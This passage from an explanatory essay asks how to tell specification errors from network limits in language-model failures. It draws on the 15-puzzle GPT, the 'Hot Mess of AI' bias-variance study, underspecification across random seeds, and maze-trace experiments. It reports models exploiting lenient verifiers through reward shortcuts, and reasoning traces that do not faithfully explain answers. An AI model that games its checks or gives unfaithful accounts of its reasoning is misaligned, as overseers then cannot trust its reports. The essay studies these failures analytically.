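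Training also changed the results. Jiang and Zhai trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on orderings described in other words, then tested them on "in front of" and "behind". Copies trained on labelled examples answered every question correctly for the relations they had practised, but scored about 55% on the new one, no better than the untrained model. A copy trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers and a bonus for agreement between rewordings, rose from 56% to 81% on the original version. This matched the 27-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model's size did not explain its earlier poor result. On lines of 256 names or more, however, its answers to the two versions agreed less often than expected by chance. The two kinds of training also used different data and amounts of computation, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning generalises better.

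Measurements inside the untrained 9-billion-parameter model support the view that it had more information than its answers showed. On short lines, a linear formula could recover the right answer from the model's internal activity even where its output was biased. On longer, reworded lines, the answer was harder to recover at the place where the researchers looked. Some failures therefore arise after the network has computed the answer, and others probably arise earlier.

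### A model that knows only the 15 puzzle

Outsiders have to guess what is in most of the training text for all these models. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT, only on solutions to the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order in a four-by-four frame with one empty square.

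Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for a full stop. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board. Each later token names the next tile to move, until a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. A "teacher" program solved a million random boards, and the GPT learned to predict the next token in these solutions. The objective and all the training text are known, and there was no post-training.

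The model reproduced the teacher's exact moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. There are over ten trillion solvable boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. When Bhatia gave it a board one move away from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with an already solved board, where the right response was an immediate full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

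Bhatia attributes this to the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million most likely contained none. The model's accuracy is close to perfect on the kinds of boards common in training and drops steeply on easier ones. He notes that people who learn the puzzle show the opposite pattern and do worse on harder boards.

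The training text did include nearly solved boards, however. Each of its million sentences passes through a position one move from the solution, then ends with the correct last move and a full stop. But no sentence started from such a position. A model that kept track of the tiles and chose each move by their current arrangement would still have made the correct move. The actual model must have learned something that depends on how the sentence starts or how far it has gone, which worked just as well on random boards.

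Neither the random sampling of boards nor the next-token objective rewarded wrong moves, so the specification was correct in the narrow sense. It was also incomplete, because many different predictors fit a million scrambled boards and only some of them can handle an easy one. If the choice of training examples counts as part of the specification, leaving out easy boards was a specification error, and the obvious repair would be to add some. The network had the capacity to solve the puzzle, but the way it learned determined which of the possible predictors it became. Complete knowledge of the objective and the training text is enough to explain why a network could fail on easy boards, but not to explain why this one did or to predict whether another, trained from different random starting weights, would fail in the same way.

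Whether the failure counts as emergent depends on the sense of the word. Bhatia's test does not compare models of different sizes, so there is no evidence that the failure appears with scale. It was unintended and is surprising at first, but anyone who had worked out how rare easy boards are could have suspected it in advance. It is unclear whether the failure is emergent in the sense that concerns wholes and parts. No sentence in the training data contains the illegal moves, so the model did not copy them, which makes the failure more like the voltage in quartz than a programmed property. The stricter test of Krakauer and colleagues would require finding a compact variable inside the network and showing that the wrong moves depend on it. That variable might track progress through the solution instead of the arrangement of the tiles.

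## What it would take to separate the causes

Separating a specification error from a fault in the network can mean three things. One is to define the two causes distinctly. Another is to change one cause while holding the other fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. The most ambitious is to say what share of the failure each cause accounts for, such as 60% for the training text and 40% for the architecture.

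The causes of a failure are easier to define than to separate. A failure comes from the objective if every perfect learner would make it, from the network if none would, and from underspecification if only some would. Bhatia trained a small network only on solutions to the 15 puzzle and had all the information these definitions require. By these definitions, his network's wrong moves on easy boards count as underspecification. But he would have had to train more networks to find out whether including easy boards in the training text or using a different network would have prevented those moves.

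Training more networks would not have shown what share of a failure each cause accounts for. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a network, and only the one trained with the lenient verifier learned to list labels. This doesn't show that the verifier accounts for 100% of that shortcut, because a network that never produced such a list would have avoided it even with the lenient verifier.

An intervention can also fix a failure without showing what kind of failure it was. For example, a two-layer transformer learned to multiply after it was given an extra training target, even though nothing was wrong with its original objective.

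Only the developer can retrain a commercial model, so outsiders would like a test that works on the finished one.

### Reading the cause from the pattern of errors

One could try to separate the causes by asking a model the same question many times. We might expect a model that learned the wrong lesson to give the same wrong answer every time, and a model that can't do the task to give different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their own question is whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

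They split a model's error into a consistent and an inconsistent part,

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as the inconsistent share,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let f be the model's answer on one try, written the same way, and f̂ the average of its answers over many tries. With squared error, the split is

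E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²,

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences over the options and E is the average over tries. For a whole test, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a version based on cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in next-word prediction:

E[−log f(right option)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)].

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The two versions gave similar patterns. The table uses squared error, which is easier to work through by hand, to score four ways of answering one question with four options.

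| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Never right, each wrong option equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A model that always picks the same wrong option is off by 1 on that option and by 1 on the right one, so its squared error is 2 and its variance is 0. A model that chooses at random among four options has an average answer of 0.25 for each, so its squared bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. It is wrong three times out of four, with a squared error of 2 each time, so its average squared error is 1.5, and the remaining 0.75 is variance.

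The model that is right nine times in ten has the highest incoherence, although it always makes the same mistake. Whenever a model's wrong answers to a question all fall on one option, its incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. Incoherence can therefore be high simply because the model is often right, even when its wrong answers are all the same.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on advanced science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about matters such as self-preservation. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. For most of the results on frontier models, they asked for a probability for each option instead of a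 single choice, so that answers could reflect uncertainty. A model that gives every option 25% on every try has an incoherence of 0.

Their firmest result is that incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, even though average accuracy was about the same in both. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the models. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. This objection doesn't refute the correlation, but it makes its interpretation less certain.

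Model size had mixed effects. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a simple function. As the size of these transformers increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

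In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the results on model size lean against the paper's claim, since incoherence in Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that incoherence clearly rises in two of the three settings in its main comparison. But one of those two is a survey in which people ranked animals, institutions and AI models by intelligence and coherence, which is weak evidence about errors on a test. RobertM also objects that a broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly "coherent" by the paper's definition. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments on the post that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

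RobertM's most relevant objection is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The smallest transformers in the imitation experiment consistently missed the minimum because they could not follow the program's steps, not because they had learned a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a propensity. He may be right that it matters little for predicting behaviour, but it does matter for choosing a repair.

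The paper itself allows for this. It divides bias further,

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec,

where bias_mesa is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and bias_spec is the distance between the training objective and what the developers intended. Only bias_spec is a specification error. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, and they do not measure the two parts separately. To do so, they would have had to know which answer training favoured, and no number of repeated answers reveals that.

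### Why consistent errors can have any cause

Specification errors and network limits can each produce both patterns. The examples for the network limit in this table are invented.

| | Same wrong answer every time | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The verifier accepts a list of labels, and the model always writes the list | The reward gives nothing for "I don't know", and the model guesses |
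| Network limit | A network that can't follow a long series of swaps always returns the starting order | The same network returns some order at random |

Rewarded guessing is the clearest case against the proposal. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an incoherence of 0.5, and a developer who saw only the scatter in its answers might conclude that the reward was fine.

Several models from 2024 almost always gave the same wrong number on some versions of the Alice problem about brothers and sisters. The consistency of their answers doesn't show what caused the error.

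The way a program picks tokens can change a model's error-incoherence even when the weights, the training text and the specification error stay the same. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to give an invalid conclusion a probability of 70% and the valid one 30%. Its error-incoherence is 0.3 if the program samples from these probabilities and 0 if the program always takes the most probable answer.

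Repetition does rule out some explanations, since an answer that is wrong in 30 tries out of 30 is not an unlucky sample. Repetition also helps in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to group size but the bias did not change. Averaging can therefore help with scattered errors, whatever their cause, but not with consistent ones.

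### Models that pass the same tests and then diverge

All these measurements come from asking one trained model the same question repeatedly. In the older statistical sense, bias and variance describe how results differ when the model is retrained with different random numbers or a different sample of data, which is closer to what a test for underspecification requires.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) carried out such retraining. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies' accuracy was almost equal on ordinary test images but varied much more on stress tests, such as pixelated images. In another experiment, classifiers for an eye disease scored similarly on the usual test but differed on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.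 The researchers also trained copies of BERT, an early language model, and found that those with similar scores differed in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation.

A tester with only one of these copies could ask it the same question a thousand times and get the same wrong answer, while the copy from the next seed gave the right one. The error would have an incoherence of 0 even though the training didn't require it. For logic tasks, the corresponding experiment would train several copies on examples in which every valid conclusion is true, then ask each about the robins. If some copies judge by truth and others by validity, the examples probably didn't determine which rule the copies learned.

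Divergence is still not proof, because some copies may have failed to learn what the examples did determine. Their scores on the training task therefore need checking too. Agreement is also inconclusive, because a tendency that all the networks share, as in the reversal curse, can produce the same behavior as a requirement of the objective.

### Why written reasoning does not settle the cause

Looking for the cause of a failure in the steps that a reasoning model writes out assumes that those steps produced the answer. For example, a model that writes "robins are birds, so the conclusion follows" seems to have judged the conclusion by its truth, but only if it reached its answer through that step. A research group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University has tested this assumption on mazes.

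For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training answers came from A*, a standard search program that repeatedly explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken so far and h(n) an estimate of the steps still needed. The program also printed a trace, a line for each square it added to its list or finished with. Because every line has an exact meaning, another program could check the traces that the trained models wrote. That is hardly possible for the pages of loose English that commercial models produce.

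One group of models was trained on mazes with their correct traces and solutions. A second group was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with each maze paired with another maze's trace. A third was trained on solutions without traces. The training mazes were either Wilson mazes, which have no loops, or Searchformer-style grids, which have randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a legal path.

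| Trained on | Wilson mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

Traces helped a great deal, even when they came from a different maze. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others or better. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that the model benefits more from a consistent format than from a meaningful one. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam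 and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama and Qwen models on question answering, where training on incorrect steps with correct final answers gave better results than training on correct steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct solutions and valid traces are only loosely connected in the models trained on correct traces. The evidence for this is weaker on familiar mazes. When the Wilson model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single illegal step made a trace invalid. But in a test with a smaller training set, the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 88% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52% on the hardest.

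The swapped traces show that a model can reach right answers without meaningful steps, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them. To test that, one has to change the steps while the model is working and see whether the answer changes. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) does something similar with mathematics problems. It looks for single tokens after which the model's chance of reaching the right answer drops sharply. When the researchers removed such a token from a failed attempt and let the model continue, the model recovered in many cases, so the written tokens do affect the outcome. In one example, however, the chance of success dropped at different tokens from those where the visible calculation error occurred.

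*State over Tokens* (2025) holds that both findings are compatible: the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but they don't faithfully explain it. Similarly, a person's shorthand notes can be useful to the writer and misleading to anyone else.

Training with rewards can widen the gap. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further, rewarding correct solutions regardless of the traces. The model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces went from solving 56% of Searchformer-style mazes to solving 89%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson model's traces did not deteriorate in this way, so the decline is not inevitable, but a reward that doesn't depend on the steps does nothing to prevent it.

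A long reasoning trace is also poor evidence that the problem overtaxed the network. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a transformer trained on complicated mazes that often wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls, sometimes until it ran out of room. They also report an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept its answer whether or not it was right. People who diagnose failures by reading traces may be open to the same effect.

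Even if a trace were perfectly faithful, and the model said "yes" because robins are birds, the trace would explain only how the model reached that answer. It would not show whether the training text favoured judging by truth, whether the text allowed either rule, or whether the network could not learn the better one. The cause lies in the earlier training, which the trace does not record.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

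A researcher with access to training can vary the causes directly, but can't work out how much each contributes if the causes interact. In a hypothetical example, a model takes a reward shortcut only if its verifier was lenient and the tasks are hard.

| Rate of shortcuts | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient verifier | 0% | 40% |

A strict verifier removes all the shortcuts in the 40% case, so the verifier seems to account for 100% of them. Making the tasks easy also removes them all, so difficulty seems to account for 100% as well. Giving each cause half would make the shares add up, but that split is a convention that nothing in the table supports.

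Statisticians often use analysis of variance for such questions. It measures how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with each factor alone and how much with their combination. If all four cells are equally common, the verifier, difficulty and their interaction each account for a third of the variation. If 90% of the tasks are hard and everything else stays the same, the verifier's share rises to 82%, and difficulty and the interaction account for 9% each. The shares change only because the mix of tasks changed, since the model behaves exactly as before in every cell.

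The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in 1974, in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, against attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall is due to each. Shares make sense when the contributions add together. Otherwise, an analysis of variance describes one population in one set of conditions, and the shares can change when the conditions do. Lewontin recommended studying how each genotype develops in each environment, which means keeping the whole table instead of reducing it to percentages.

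The division of bias in *The Hot Mess of AI* runs into the same difficulty. For one question, let i be the intended answer, d the answer that training favours and r the model's average answer, each written as a list of numbers like y above. Then i − r = (i − d) + (d − r), and squaring gives

‖i − r‖² = ‖i − d‖² + ‖d − r‖² + 2(i − d)·(d − r).

If the intended answer is A, training favours B and the model always says C, the specification error is 2, the model's departure from its training is 2 and the third term is −2. The squared bias is therefore 2, the same as each of the first two terms alone. If the model always says A instead, the first two terms stay the same, but the third is −4 and the squared bias is 0. The model is then right only because it failed to learn what its training favoured. The third term belongs to neither cause, so there is no natural way to divide the squared bias between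 them.

Interactions also occur in real experiments. The reward that led the larger of Guan and colleagues' two Qwen models to learn to refuse had no effect on the smaller one, so the reward's effect depends on the network. In the maze experiments, swapping the traces lowered accuracy on long-corridor mazes by 1.4 points after training on Wilson mazes and raised it by 9.1 points after training on Searchformer-style ones. These results are for single models, so the 1.4-point drop may be chance. Emergent misalignment also required both a flaw in the training text and a network that generalised from it very broadly.

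Reviews usually name several causes together. Song and colleagues trace cognitive biases in language models to three sources: human errors in the pre-training text, the transformer's causal mask, which lets each position use only the text before it, and post-training on the preferences of people who are themselves biased. For counting failures, they list how text is divided into tokens, how the network represents positions, and the composition of the training text. Because such lists combine results from studies of different models and biases, they show that each cause matters in some cases, but not that all of them contributed to any one failure, or how much each contributed. Song and colleagues add that the root causes of some failures have not been fully analyzed, including failures on tasks where a model has to combine several facts.

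A comparison that seems to isolate one cause may change two. Song and colleagues cite evidence that the reversal curse does not affect BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. BERT differs from a GPT model in both its training objective and its architecture, which has no causal mask, so left-to-right prediction, the causal mask, or both could explain the curse.

### What controlled interventions can answer

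A developer can still find out what to change. Two training runs that differ only in the verifier are a good way to test whether a stricter verifier will remove the shortcuts on the tasks users bring. This works even though the question of what share of the shortcuts is due to the verifier may have no answer. Interaction between causes can even make the repair easier, because if a failure needs two causes at once, the developer can fix it by removing whichever is simpler to remove.

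The answer holds only for the conditions tested. An experiment on easy tasks alone would have found no difference between the verifiers in the invented table, and a developer might have kept the lenient one. If Guan and colleagues had tried their corrected reward on only one of their two models, they would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose. Varying several causes in the same experiment is therefore safer than varying each in a separate one.

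The experiment for reasoning failures would test every combination of two objectives, two sets of training text and two architectures. Small models would be enough, and they would be trained from scratch on simple facts about an invented world and on questions like the one about the robins.

- In one training text, all the valid conclusions are true and all the invalid ones false. In the other, validity and truth vary independently.
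- One objective is next-word prediction on the correct answers. The other is reinforcement learning with a verifier that checks the answer. Both groups would need the same short pre-training, because a network that has learned nothing produces no answers worth rewarding.
- One network is a transformer. The other is a recurrent network of similar size, which reads the text one token at a time and carries a summary forward.

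This makes eight combinations, so with ten random seeds for each, the researchers would train 80 models. They would test every model on new questions in which truth and validity differ, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They would also test it on ordinary questions to check that it had learned its training task. The training settings would have to be tuned separately for each network, or one might do worse only because the settings suited the other.

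| Result on the new questions | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Failures only where truth and validity coincided in training | The text left the rule open, and the networks settled on truth |
| One network fails under both texts and both objectives | That network cannot learn the rule, or cannot compute it |
| Failures only under one particular combination | The causes interact, and neither has a share of its own |
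| Copies with different seeds disagree | Training did not settle the matter, if all copies did well on the ordinary questions |

An experiment of this size is feasible, since Valmeekam and colleagues trained each of their maze models, with about 380 million parameters, on two graphics processors. They varied the mazes, the traces and the later reinforcement learning but kept the architecture fixed, so their study already covers part of the design.

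The results would be harder to apply to the largest models. Their developers can't afford 80 full training runs, and a failure may depend on a scale that small models don't reach. Developers can still test combinations of the factors that are cheaper to vary late in training. For example, they could train several saved copies of the same model with each combination of two verifiers and two sets of tasks. Outsiders can do this only with open models.
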